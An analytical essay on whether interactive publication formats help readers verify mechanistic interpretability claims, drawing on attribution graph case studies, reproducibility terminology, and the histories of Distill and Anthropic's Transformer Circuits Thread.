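# Whether interactive publication formats make interpretability claims easier to verify

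## What an interpretability claim says and what checking it involves

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between the input and the output. Researchers often publish their work on web pages instead of in fixed documents, with figures readers can operate, models they can run on their own inputs, or code that recomputes the results. These formats might help readers find out whether a claim is true. They might also only make the claim clearer and more convincing, which can happen even if the claim is false. Their effect depends a good deal on the kind of claim and on what counts as checking it.

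An interpretability claim is a statement about what some part of a neural network represents, or about how the network computes a result. Networks need explaining because nobody writes their behaviour down in advance. A language model trained on large amounts of text learns its own strategies for predicting the next word, and these are encoded in billions of numerical operations. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, says the strategies arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare interpretability work to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. They think the field has too often skipped the test and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

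### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A network's basic units are neurons, each of which takes a numerical value (its activation) at every position in the input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it spreads each concept over many neurons and only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are directions or units inside the network that stand for something a person can name, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out one computation. These terms are less precise than they sound, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

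A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find features in a model. It takes the activations x from one point in the model, converts them into a long list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations x̂, the second penalizes having many features on at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry in the list will match one concept. The rebuilt activations are never exact, and using them in place of the originals can make the model much worse. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

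A transcoder is a related tool that takes a layer's input and predicts its output through a sparse list of features, so that a researcher can follow influence from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which each feature can contribute to every later layer, and substituted it for the corresponding parts of the model to create a "replacement model". On an 18-layer test model, the largest version picked the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder misses. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between positions in the text. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but not necessarily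 by the same mechanism.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how this corrected model processes one prompt. Its nodes stand for input words, active features, errors and possible outputs. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the graph. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Much of what a reader sees in the final diagram comes from the next step, in which a researcher reads the texts on which each feature is most active, labels the feature, and groups features with related roles into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel,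 Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time needed to annotate one graph fully by hand at one to two hours.

An intervention changes the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Researchers can suppress a feature, strengthen it or replace it with another. Because the graph describes a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues use it to form hypotheses about the real model, then test them by intervening on the real model. Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the technique makes effects on features before a chosen layer agree with the graph by construction. A figure in which suppressing one feature weakens its neighbour may therefore show a result that was guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the technique does not guarantee.

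### Three strengths of claim

In the introductory example of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The researchers concluded that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step and also uses the direct association.

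"The model first represents Texas" could mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that certain features are active when Texas is relevant. A stronger claim is that those features cause the model to output "Austin". The strongest is that the model generally answers such questions by working out the state and then looking up its capital.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistics of cause and effect to identify which evidence supports which claim. Observing that some features are active on the Dallas prompt supports the claim that "Texas" can be read from the model's activity at that point. It does not show whether the rest of the network uses that information. An intervention can show this, but only for the conditions tested, and a successful one does not show that the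 features are the only mechanism, because another route may do the same job. The Dallas paper itself reports another route. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish the average effect of an intervention over many prompts from the counterfactual question of what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activity had been different. They consider the counterfactual much harder to establish.

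*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), a joint report from several laboratories, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds any two numbers. It can also show how the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas without showing how it stores facts.

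Authors do not always make clear which claim they are making. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. This is a count of ambiguous sentences, not false findings, because the comparison relies on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely and by convention. Still, a reader checking such a sentence first has to decide what would make it wrong.

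### Five kinds of checking

Inspection means looking at the evidence the authors display and judging whether it fits the claim. Re-execution means running the authors' code on their data to see whether it gives the reported result. Reanalysis means keeping the data and the model but changing some of the authors' choices, such as where to prune or how to group features. Independent replication tests the same claim with new code, new data or another model. A test of generalization measures how far the claim holds beyond the cases the authors based it on.

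The list runs from weaker to stronger checks, where a stronger check leaves fewer of the authors' decisions in place. Re-execution will usually reproduce a bug in the code, while replication by people who write their own code usually will not. The order is not strict, because a claim can replicate even if the original code no longer runs, and a careful re-execution can uncover an error that a hurried replication would miss.

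Other sciences have names for most of these activities, but Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, called the language "nonstandard and unsettled". They distinguished three kinds of reproducibility, which Samuel and Mietchen (2023) summarize in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*. Methods reproducibility requires enough detail about the procedures and data for someone else to repeat them exactly. Results reproducibility means getting the same results while matching the original procedures and data as closely as possible. Inferential reproducibility means reaching the same scientific conclusions, whether through reanalysis or an independent replication. Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017) points out that scientists can agree on the findings and still draw different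 conclusions from them. This can easily happen in interpretability, where the finding is often a pattern of activations and the conclusion is a label such as "Texas".

| Check | What stays the same | What changes | Nearest kind of reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The evidence on display | Only the person judging it | None; it relies on the openness that methods reproducibility requires |
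| Re-execution | Code, data and model | The person and the computer | Methods |
| Reanalysis | Data and model | Choices in the analysis | Inferential |
| Independent replication | The claim | Code, data or model | Results, or inferential if the methods differ |
| Test of generalization | The claim | The range of cases | None; it goes beyond the original result |

Part of the confusion is historical. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), investigators in the early 1990s, including some who processed seismic recordings, began to use "reproducible research" for studies that came with all their data and code. Elsewhere the same word meant collecting new data to see whether a finding held up. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery took its definitions from the science of measurement and used "replicability" to mean reusing the original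 study's materials, the reverse of the usage in computational science. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that the association later swapped the two definitions when a standards body asked it to match other fields. Papers from before and after the swap therefore use the two words in opposite senses.

Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some authors treat "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms, while two other groups distinguish them in opposite ways, and saw no remedy except to define the terms every time. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) notes that definitions also often leave unclear whether re-creating a result requires identical output. The National Academies settled on "reproducibility" for the same data and code, "replicability" for new data on the same question,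 and "generalizability" for other contexts or populations. The names of the five checks used here avoid the first two terms where possible, and "replication" always implies that something in the code, the data or the model is new.

### The formats

A static paper consists of text and fixed images. An interactive figure is one the reader can operate, but it shows only results the authors computed beforehand. In the interface that Lindsey and colleagues publish with their case studies, a reader can point at a node to see the texts that activate it, follow arrows through the graph and assemble groups of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) comes with a similar viewer for a Dallas circuit that its authors found by another method in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The reader can filter out weak connections, hide nodes that do not lead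 to the output, and read the contexts in which each signal is strongest.

A live demo removes that limit, at least for inputs. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type a prompt and get an attribution graph for it without running the model on their own computer. People had generated over 7,000 of these graphs by the time *The Circuits Research Landscape* was published. An executable article instead includes the code and data needed to recompute its figures and numbers. A popular format is the Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code, explanation and output.

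These formats support different checks. Interactive figures help only with inspection. A live demo lets a reader try the method on new prompts, which is a small test of generalization, though it still uses the authors' software and most of their settings. Executable articles allow re-execution, and also reanalysis if the reader can change the code. None of these formats provides an independent replication, because that requires someone to make something new. For replication, a static paper that fully describes the method and links to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) could well be more useful than any interactive feature.

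### The Dallas claim under each check

To check the claim, a reader opens the graph for the Dallas prompt and looks at the features labeled "Texas". Their example texts should be about Texas, and arrows should run from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to a group of features that promotes the word "Austin". The reader then looks at the intervention results. Lindsey and colleagues report that suppressing the "Dallas" features weakens the "Texas" features but has little effect on the group that makes the model name a capital. In a more demanding test, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because the hypothesis predicted that particular wrong answer, this is better evidence than just losing the right answer, which almost any damage to a model could cause.

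Inspection would count against the claim if it showed that the "Texas" features fire on Southern place names of all kinds, or that suppressing them leaves the answer at "Austin". Readers cannot inspect the cases that were left out, however. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. They also report fixing their labels and groupings before measuring the interventions, which prevents the results from influencing the labels, though readers have to take their word for it.

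No one outside Anthropic can re-run the computation behind the original claim. To aid replication, Ameisen and colleagues shared guidance on building transcoders, details of the pruning method and the code for the interface, but not the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku or the transcoder they trained on it. By contrast, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) names the public parts used to build its graphs on Gemma-2-2B, an open model: the weights, a transcoder with 426,000 features, and version 0.4.1 of circuit-tracer, an open software library for generating attribution graphs. Someone with the same parts could regenerate a published Dallas graph for Gemma and compare the two. A failure might be a missing "Texas" group, a different answer, or a program that crashes. A change in the software could also cause any of these, so the version number matters. A success would show that the computation gives the reported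 result, but not whether "Texas" was the right label.

Reanalysis tests how features were labeled and selected. In a public graph for the Gemma version of the Dallas prompt, a person selected 22 features and sorted them into five named groups. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, counted 1,182 features above their influence threshold on the same prompt, so the diagram uses fewer than 2% of the candidates. They designed a test of how much the selection matters. It kept the Dallas prompt fixed, paired it with the other 49 US states, and varied only the set of features that represented the Dallas circuit: the human selection, an automatic one, the most influential features without labels, and a control with shuffled labels. If the Texas step appeared under the human selection but under no reasonable alternative, the claim would reflect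 the person's choices more than the model.

Patel and colleagues give a reason not to treat the human grouping as the gold standard. On 15 other prompts, they had one language model group the features, then tested whether a language model could pick out, from ten descriptions, the one that belonged to a given group. It succeeded 67% of the time with groups made by people and 81% with automatic groups of roughly similar size. On a second test, which used example texts, the two kinds of group did equally well. These scores measure how well the features in a group fit together under its description, not whether the model under study uses the group, so two reanalyses could both score well and still disagree about the circuit.

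Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also replicated the result independently in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, a similar question and traced its answer through ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features. They found 257 influential neurons and chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those of Lindsey and colleagues, including "Texas". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as the claim predicts. Changing the activity of any group except the one for the general notion of a state altered the model's top answer.

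With a different model and different units, the agreement is hard to put down to a quirk of Anthropic's transcoder. It is not free of human choice, since people picked the 23 neurons, and for each group the authors display the effect at one chosen strength. Had the replication failed, the conclusion would have been less clear than one might like. Claude could represent Texas while Llama does not. A failure in a second model counts against the claim as a statement about language models, and only weakly against it as a statement about Claude 3.5 Haiku. (Several groups have also re-implemented the attribution graph method itself.)

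Testing generalization means checking whether the middle step also appears on prompts other than the Dallas one. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts on the same pattern, 50 with a US state as the middle step and 50 with a country, and ran them through Gemma-2-2B. Their automatic procedure found a group of features for the middle step in 97. They checked the other three by hand and found that the procedure had missed the relevant features in two, while the pruned graph for the third contained none. Suppressing the middle step lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it, including on prompts the model had originally got wrong. If the middle step had appeared in only, say, 30 of the 100 prompts, the claim about a general routine would have failed, even though the claim about Dallas could still have been true.

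This is good evidence that the Texas step was not specific to one prompt. However, it covers only one sentence pattern in one small model, and the original experiments suggest that the routine may have limits. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places other than US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly before the answer changed. They suggest that those features fit the circuit less naturally.

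The Dallas claim does well across the five checks. But most of the work that went beyond inspection came from people who had open weights and shared software, and who wrote further code of their own. The interactive graph may have helped them see what to look for, but we can't tell from this example whether it did, or whether the text and the method description would have been enough.

### The argument for interactive formats, and the argument against

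The case that interactive formats make claims easier to verify rests on five premises:

1. The formats put more of the evidence in front of readers than a static paper does.
2. Readers use what the formats offer.
3. Readers who use it judge the evidence well, accepting true claims and rejecting false ones more reliably than they otherwise would.
4. The code runs, and goes on running after publication.
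5. What the reader sees or recomputes bears on the claim the authors actually make.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false, though not every format depends on every premise. An interactive figure needs only a page that still loads, whereas an executable article is of little use once its software no longer runs. Not every reader has to take part, either, because if three specialists work through a graph, find a mistake and publish it, everyone else benefits. Defenders of the formats can therefore accept that most readers scroll past the interactive parts, as long as the few who use them are competent and report what they find.

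The last premise is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with design. Suppose a paper claims that a model answers capital questions in general by first identifying the state, and supplies a complete interactive graph of the Dallas prompt. Readers may explore every node and judge each one correctly, but this would only give them a well-founded belief about the Dallas prompt, not about capital questions in general.

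The opposing thesis is that interactive formats persuade without enabling replication, even when everyone acts in good faith. Authors choose the prompts, write the labels and decide which controls exist, so readers explore only what the authors laid out. Finding the "Texas" group by clicking through a graph can feel like a discovery, even though someone put it there for readers to find. On this view, the format makes readers more likely to accept both true and false claims. Replication also requires materials that aren't in the display, such as weights, trained transcoders and a record of the prompts on which the method failed, and authors can publish a polished interface without releasing any of them.

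Two observations support the thesis. First, a typical feature display consists of the texts on which a unit is most active, and Sharkey and colleagues note that reading such texts often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. False explanations can also pass much stricter tests. Second, the interfaces are hard to use. Lindsey and colleagues say that theirs takes some time to master and that readers can follow the paper without it. Readers who skip the interface get the simplified diagrams and the reassurance that the full evidence is one click away.

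Defenders of the opposing thesis also have to show that interactive versions make readers more confident without making them more accurate, and that releasing an interface does nothing to bring about replications. Either claim could be true without the other. A format might help readers inspect a result but contribute nothing to replication, or it might not help readers at all while its shared code saves a replicator months of work. The two sides predict different results when errors are planted in a paper. If the five premises hold, people who read the interactive version should catch more of the errors than people who read the static one. If the opposing thesis is right, they should catch no more and feel surer of what they have read.

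## Explanatory journals and how interpretability came to publish on the web

An explorable explanation is a text with a working model inside it. The reader changes a setting, such as how large a step a network takes when it learns from an error, and the figure redraws to show the effect. The form suits teaching because a reader learning about a standard training method has little reason to doubt the lesson and mostly wants a feel for how the method behaves. Interpretability researchers later used the same form for new claims, some of which could easily be wrong. They did so largely through one journal, Distill. Its backers described their hopes for it when it opened in 2017, and its editors explained their disappointments when they stopped publishing in 2021.

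### What Distill set out to do

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at the AI research group Google Brain, were the founding editors of Distill, an online machine learning journal. Nielsen (2017) announced the launch on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor whose research arm supported the journal. OpenAI and DeepMind also took part. Nielsen, who sat on the steering committee, thought most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s" and that "readers" was no longer an adequate word for Distill's audience. In the ideal article, they would "change models, try out different hypotheses, and immediately see what happens".

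That would let readers check ideas as well as learn them, since a hypothesis they try out may fail. But Nielsen was describing an aspiration. The articles available at launch explained existing methods, including attention and t-SNE, a technique for drawing complicated data in two dimensions. One came closer to the ideal by letting readers feed examples into a small handwriting network and watch its activations as it ran.

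Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* lists the journal's reasons for existing, most of which concern communication. Clear writing would reduce "research debt", the editors' term for the extra work that hurried papers leave to readers. New notations and pictures would help people have new ideas. Researchers whose work did not fit in a PDF would get credit for it without also writing a conventional "proxy paper". The editors also wanted more transparency, meaning that people should understand machine learning well enough to control it. They did not mention making papers easier to check. The journal's $10,000 prizes were also for "communicating and refining ideas".

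Distill adopted peer review mainly so that universities and employers would count its articles as real publications. For the same reason, it had a serial number, permanent identifiers for its articles and a place in Google Scholar, as other journals do.

### Why interpretability researchers published there

Interpretability suited Distill partly because Olah worked on it, and partly because it was hard to publish elsewhere. Conference reviewers tended to want a table showing that a new method beat the old ones, which a study of what the parts of a network do may not have. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, an account of publishing in Distill, Greydanus recalls Olah explaining that "there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss", meaning its error on new data. Greydanus compares Distill articles to natural science. For example, *Activation Atlases* examined the features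 of a vision model, formed hypotheses about what they did and then tested them.

The Circuits articles, published from March 2020 to April 2021, were the most influential work of this kind. Olah, Carter, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied an image recognition network and argued that its neurons and the connections between them could be read as features and circuits. Much of the evidence was visual, such as the pictures that most strongly activate a given neuron, and a web page can hold far more of these than a conference paper. Distill published the articles as a "thread", a series the researchers could keep adding to, so they could release one piece of a large investigation at a time without having to present each as a finished study.

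Both of Distill's founding editors co-wrote the articles that did most to set the style of later interpretability publishing, which made the quality of the journal's reviewing matter more.

### Which parts of Distill served checking

Distill told prospective authors to expect three stages of review. An editor first judged whether a submission suited the journal. Outside reviewers then gave detailed comments, and after publication anyone could raise further concerns. All of this took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. When Distill published an article, it also made the article's repository public, including the reviews. If a submission wasn't published, its authors could choose whether to release its repository. The editors reviewed the earliest articles informally, before they had an official policy.

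Reviewers judged whether an article moved the field's discussion forward, whether it communicated outstandingly well, and whether it had scientific integrity. For integrity, they were supposed to check that the high-level description of the work matched the results and that the authors were open about its weaknesses. Joshi and colleagues later made a similar comparison between the wording of claims and the evidence behind them. This comparison may be the most useful thing a reviewer can do for interpretability, since the data behind a circuit diagram can be accurate while the sentence above it is too strong.

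Corrections after publication went through the same GitHub pages. If an author did not address a significant concern, the moderators could display it in the margin of the article, where readers would see it. Most journals print corrections and critical letters separately, where readers can easily miss them. Margin notes reduce that problem, but someone still has to find the error first.

Distill also ran a "discussion article", in which the editors published other researchers' comments on a much-debated paper about adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them). According to the editors, reviewers would put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when a paper mattered to the community and when their comments would count as scientific work. Of everything Distill tried, this looks most like a serious test of a claim, though the editors' account of reviewer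 effort was an impression and they gave no figures.

Public reviews, open comments and published discussions do not require interactive figures, and would work just as well for a PDF with a repository attached. The interactive diagrams were for explanation, as was most of the editors' work. The diagrams and the review mechanisms overlapped in the repository, which held the article's source, so a determined reader could inspect the code that drew a figure.

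### The complaint that Distill was a house journal

In June 2018 Kent Anderson, a former publishing executive at several medical and scientific journals, criticized Distill in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). Anderson found the open reviewing intriguing but doubted that the journal was independent or had much momentum. Google owned its web domain, and it had published ten items, only one of them that year. The editors had set aside $125,000 for prizes, with the first due at the start of 2018, but had not announced a winner. Anderson wrote to the editors and an adviser for an explanation, received no reply, and concluded that it was tempting to write Distill off as a "corporate vanity journal".

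Anderson counted authors once for each article they appeared on. The most damaging numbers from that count were that 21 of 26 authors worked at Google and 12 of the 26 had been editors. Those 12 were three people: Olah, who appeared on six articles, Carter, who appeared on five, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who appeared on one and became an editor two months after it came out. Anderson's claim that nearly half of the authors were editors is therefore misleading. But a journal in which one editor has co-written six of the ten items still has an obvious problem.

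Downes, a blogger on education and technology, replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishing, not Distill, needed to adapt. This may well have been true, but people can take work seriously even when it has been poorly checked. Readers might trust a polished article from a famous laboratory too easily, and independent review is meant to have it examined by someone with no stake in its success.

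Distill later responded to the conflict of interest with a policy that barred editors from any part in reviewing their own papers. They had to appoint an outside "acting editor" at arm's length from the authors and name that person in the public review log. The policy covered individual decisions but didn't change the small pool of editors and authors. The editors thought the pool was small because few people were interested in both research and interactive explanation.

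### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. Olah, Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, which is unusually frank about what had not worked.

The editors first discussed credit for interactive articles. They had thought of Distill as an adapter between traditional and online publishing, expecting institutions to accept interactive articles as real research if a journal published them. After four years they no longer believed this. They thought more open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while publication in a journal did not change the minds of conservative ones. The editors offered no survey to support this, but they had no motive to play down their own influence.

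They had also wrongly supposed that authors were held back by the lack of a place to publish. The real obstacle was the effort the articles took, together with the rare combination of scientific and design skill they required. Distill told authors to expect over 100 hours of writing and illustration. For some early articles, the editors put in more than 50 hours of unpaid work on diagrams, writing and presentation. Greydanus estimated that an article took about twice as long as a conference paper to prepare and twice as long to review.

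This effort matters for verification because the time a research group spends on a diagram could have gone into a further control experiment, a second model or a cleaner release of the code. Sometimes the same work helps with both explanation and verification, as when researchers build a viewer for their own use and then publish it. But most of the effort the editors described went into making things clear.

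At Distill, mentoring authors conflicted with judging their work. An editor who had helped an author for weeks then had to accept or reject the article, which was hard on both of them. Some editors contributed so much that the authors offered them co-authorship. Accepting would have rewarded the work fairly, but the editor could no longer have made an independent decision, and it would have added to the complaint that Distill published too many articles by its editors. Mentoring also came too late, because the main decisions behind an article had been made before the draft arrived. Distill eventually dropped its mentorship policy.

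The editors' own articles caused similar trouble. The editors believed these articles were good for Distill, and suspected that there were many quiet, satisfied readers for every critic. But they had held back several that they thought worth publishing because of how it looked, and they took this as a sign that a journal was the wrong structure for the work. A critic could reply that the discomfort was useful, because people should feel awkward about publishing their own work with a journal's authority.

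Burnout was the immediate cause of Distill's closure. The volunteers had conflicting goals and standards they could not keep up. Reviews had become slow and more like a typical journal's, and the editors were no longer sure the reviews were worth the wait. They also worried that Distill's existence might discourage others from starting something better.

### The argument over peer review

In the statement, the editors also asked whether any journal, not just Distill, should organize peer review. They conceded that peer review can guard against misinformation and results that do not reproduce, save researchers from reading papers that aren't worth their time, and give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere. It can also push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism, and it may be fairer when authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

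They doubted whether journal review is the best way to get these benefits, given the burden it places on everyone involved. For every paper that the public urgently needs to be right, such as one about COVID, they thought there were thousands read only by a handful of specialists, often the same people who would be asked to review them. They also thought it was unclear how well peer review catches errors. They would rather have reviewers concentrate on controversial and important papers.

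They also argued that informal review has better incentives. Authors who want comments before posting a paper have a strong reason to organize them quickly, and a colleague who agrees to help will try to improve the work instead of judging it. In formal review, authors have the most at stake but little control, while overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry.

This argument is good on speed and helpfulness but weaker on error. Uncertainty about how many mistakes reviewers catch does not show that they catch few, and the editors did not count the mistakes that Distill's own reviewers had found. A friendly colleague may well notice a bug in the code but is less likely to say that the whole method is misconceived, and authors can choose whom to ask. Of the benefits the editors listed, criticism between rival institutions seems the hardest to get informally, and it may be the most valuable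 for a claim like the Dallas circuit.

The proposal to concentrate on important papers is more promising because it would focus effort where a mistake would mislead the most people. But someone still has to decide which papers are important, recruit critics and publish their findings. If the authors do all of that themselves, they decide how severely their work is tested.

### From the journal to a laboratory's own website

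Distill's editors expected most articles like theirs to appear on independent websites. Physicists already relied heavily on posting papers themselves, and David Ha and collaborators had used Distill's open-source template to publish interactive articles on one-off sites. Like the journal, these sites gave authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, whereas joint work on one laboratory's site can look as if it belongs mainly to that laboratory.

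The best-known successor to Distill in interpretability is Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It started in December 2021 with work on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Anthropic says this work builds heavily on the Circuits articles, and Olah and Carter both moved to Anthropic. The Thread has published several of the field's central papers, including the 2025 papers on attribution graphs and the Dallas prompt. Like Distill, it uses long web articles with interactive figures, but it publishes the work of a single company's research team and does not invite general submissions.

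Publishing on its own site lets the team release work that no journal would take. Of the 47 items listed there by November 2025, 17 were collections of short updates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat the results as if a colleague had described them for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The same request appears word for word in the August 2025 *Circuits Updates*, where Kauvar (2025) reported on what happens when Claude 3.5 Haiku plays a character.

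Kauvar told the model that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It answered that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. When told it was a graduate student, or given no character, it gave the right answer. In an attribution graph for the prompt, features for speaking as a child appeared to boost features for "I don't know". Kauvar then raised one of the child features to three times its usual level and asked the model its age. It said it was five, instead of giving its normal reply that it was an AI.

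The update presents this as a simple case study that raises further questions, so it would be unreasonable to demand a full set of controls. Sharing it early gives other researchers something to test, and they can judge from the label at the top of the page how much to trust it. But a reader who follows a link straight to the circuit may miss the label and see a diagram much like those in the main papers, on the same site and from the same team. A journal signals the difference by publishing only the full papers, while readers of the Thread have to notice it themselves.

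### Who reviews the main papers now

The Thread has no equivalent of Distill's published procedure, with its editors, criteria and right to reject. For some major papers, the authors have instead invited outside researchers to comment and published their comments, an idea they took from Distill's discussion article and the original Circuits thread. A 2022 paper on superposition in very small networks ended with such comments. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported reproducing some of its basic results, and DeepMind's commenter used mathematical analysis to find a solution the authors had missed. A 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders included a replication by Neel Nanda, who trained an autoencoder on a different small model.

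A more elaborate case is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word later. They argued that Claude uses these patterns as a shared workspace for reasoning, similar in some ways to the one that a leading theory of consciousness attributes to the brain. Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), points to the outside commentary, the code, and a live demo on open models.

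The commentators included two of the scientists who developed the brain theory, four researchers on AI consciousness and moral status, and Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's authors in May and June, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their comments. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the workspace in people. The published paper includes an added analysis in which the model reads ambiguous evidence, and its early layers keep the ambiguity while its later layers settle on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache also thought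 that 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot for a workspace, and a further analysis reduced this to about six coherent ideas.

Nanda gives a separate verdict on each of the paper's claims, which few journal reviewers do in public. Nanda was convinced that the model stores intermediate steps in something like a working memory, and that the new method finds them better than an older one. Nanda was only somewhat persuaded that the method is useful in practice, and gave no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. Working from an advance draft with two junior researchers, Nanda also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The central findings held up, some in weaker form, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thought the failures might be due to their own mistakes or to Qwen being a less capable model.

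In some respects, this is better than ordinary peer review. Unlike typical reviewers, the commentators signed their comments, which readers can see in full, and one team ran new experiments and reported the ones that failed. It is weaker in that Anthropic picked the commentators and they had no power to stop publication. All three groups were enthusiastic, though the researchers on AI consciousness called the case for a global workspace "not conclusive". The enthusiasm may reflect the quality of the work, but an editor looking for a severe test would probably have included someone who rejected the approach outright.

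Such critics have to publish elsewhere. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, a critic objected to the method behind all the experiments, and complained that the paper was too big for an outsider to answer point by point in reasonable time. The complaint about size is a fair worry about the format. A web article has no page limit, so it can show much more evidence than a conference paper, but a sceptic then has more to work through.

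Some of the most rigorous tests of a paper are published later, on other sites. In May 2026 the Thread published the natural language autoencoder, a method for translating a model's internal activity into plain English. One way to judge the translation is to measure how accurately the original activity can be rebuilt from the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, tested this on a small open model by starting the training from deliberately implausible descriptions. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt the activity almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Distill's moderators could have put an unanswered objection like this in the margin of the original article, but on a laboratory's own site the laboratory decides whether to do so.

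People who reproduced the Thread's results have also described what they worked from. Those who reproduced the 2022 results wrote new code from the description in an early draft and did not use the notebook the authors released. Nanda's team singled out two appendices to the 2026 paper, one detailing the method and one giving tests to confirm that a new implementation works. Gurnee and colleagues had recommended their interactive figure for a different purpose, encouraging readers to explore it "to build an intuition" for what the method finds.

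## What interactive figures reveal and what they leave out

Interactive formats seem to give readers more evidence. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, supply displays for thousands of features, and a reader can open any of them by pointing at it. But the extra evidence helps readers check a claim only if it includes whatever might count against that claim.

Coverage is the share of relevant evidence that a reader can reach through a display. Selection is how that share was chosen, including who chose it and whether they had already seen the results. Which evidence is relevant depends on whether the claim is about one prompt or a general routine.

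Readers can see more of the material stored in an interactive figure by pointing at nodes, hiding weak arrows and moving sliders. However long they explore, they won't see any prompt, feature or dataset that the authors left out.

### Four ways to fill a figure

Most published circuits are hand-picked. The graphs that Lindsey and colleagues let readers browse come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method worked well. They supply the interactive versions because the diagrams in the text are "subjectively determined simplifications". The interactive versions show more of each chosen case, but they can't show how typical it is. In one example, readers can trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku selects the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. A sentence in a note reports that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, which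 readers couldn't learn from the rabbit graph. Hand-picked cases can still establish that a mechanism exists, which is what Lindsey and colleagues say theirs do.

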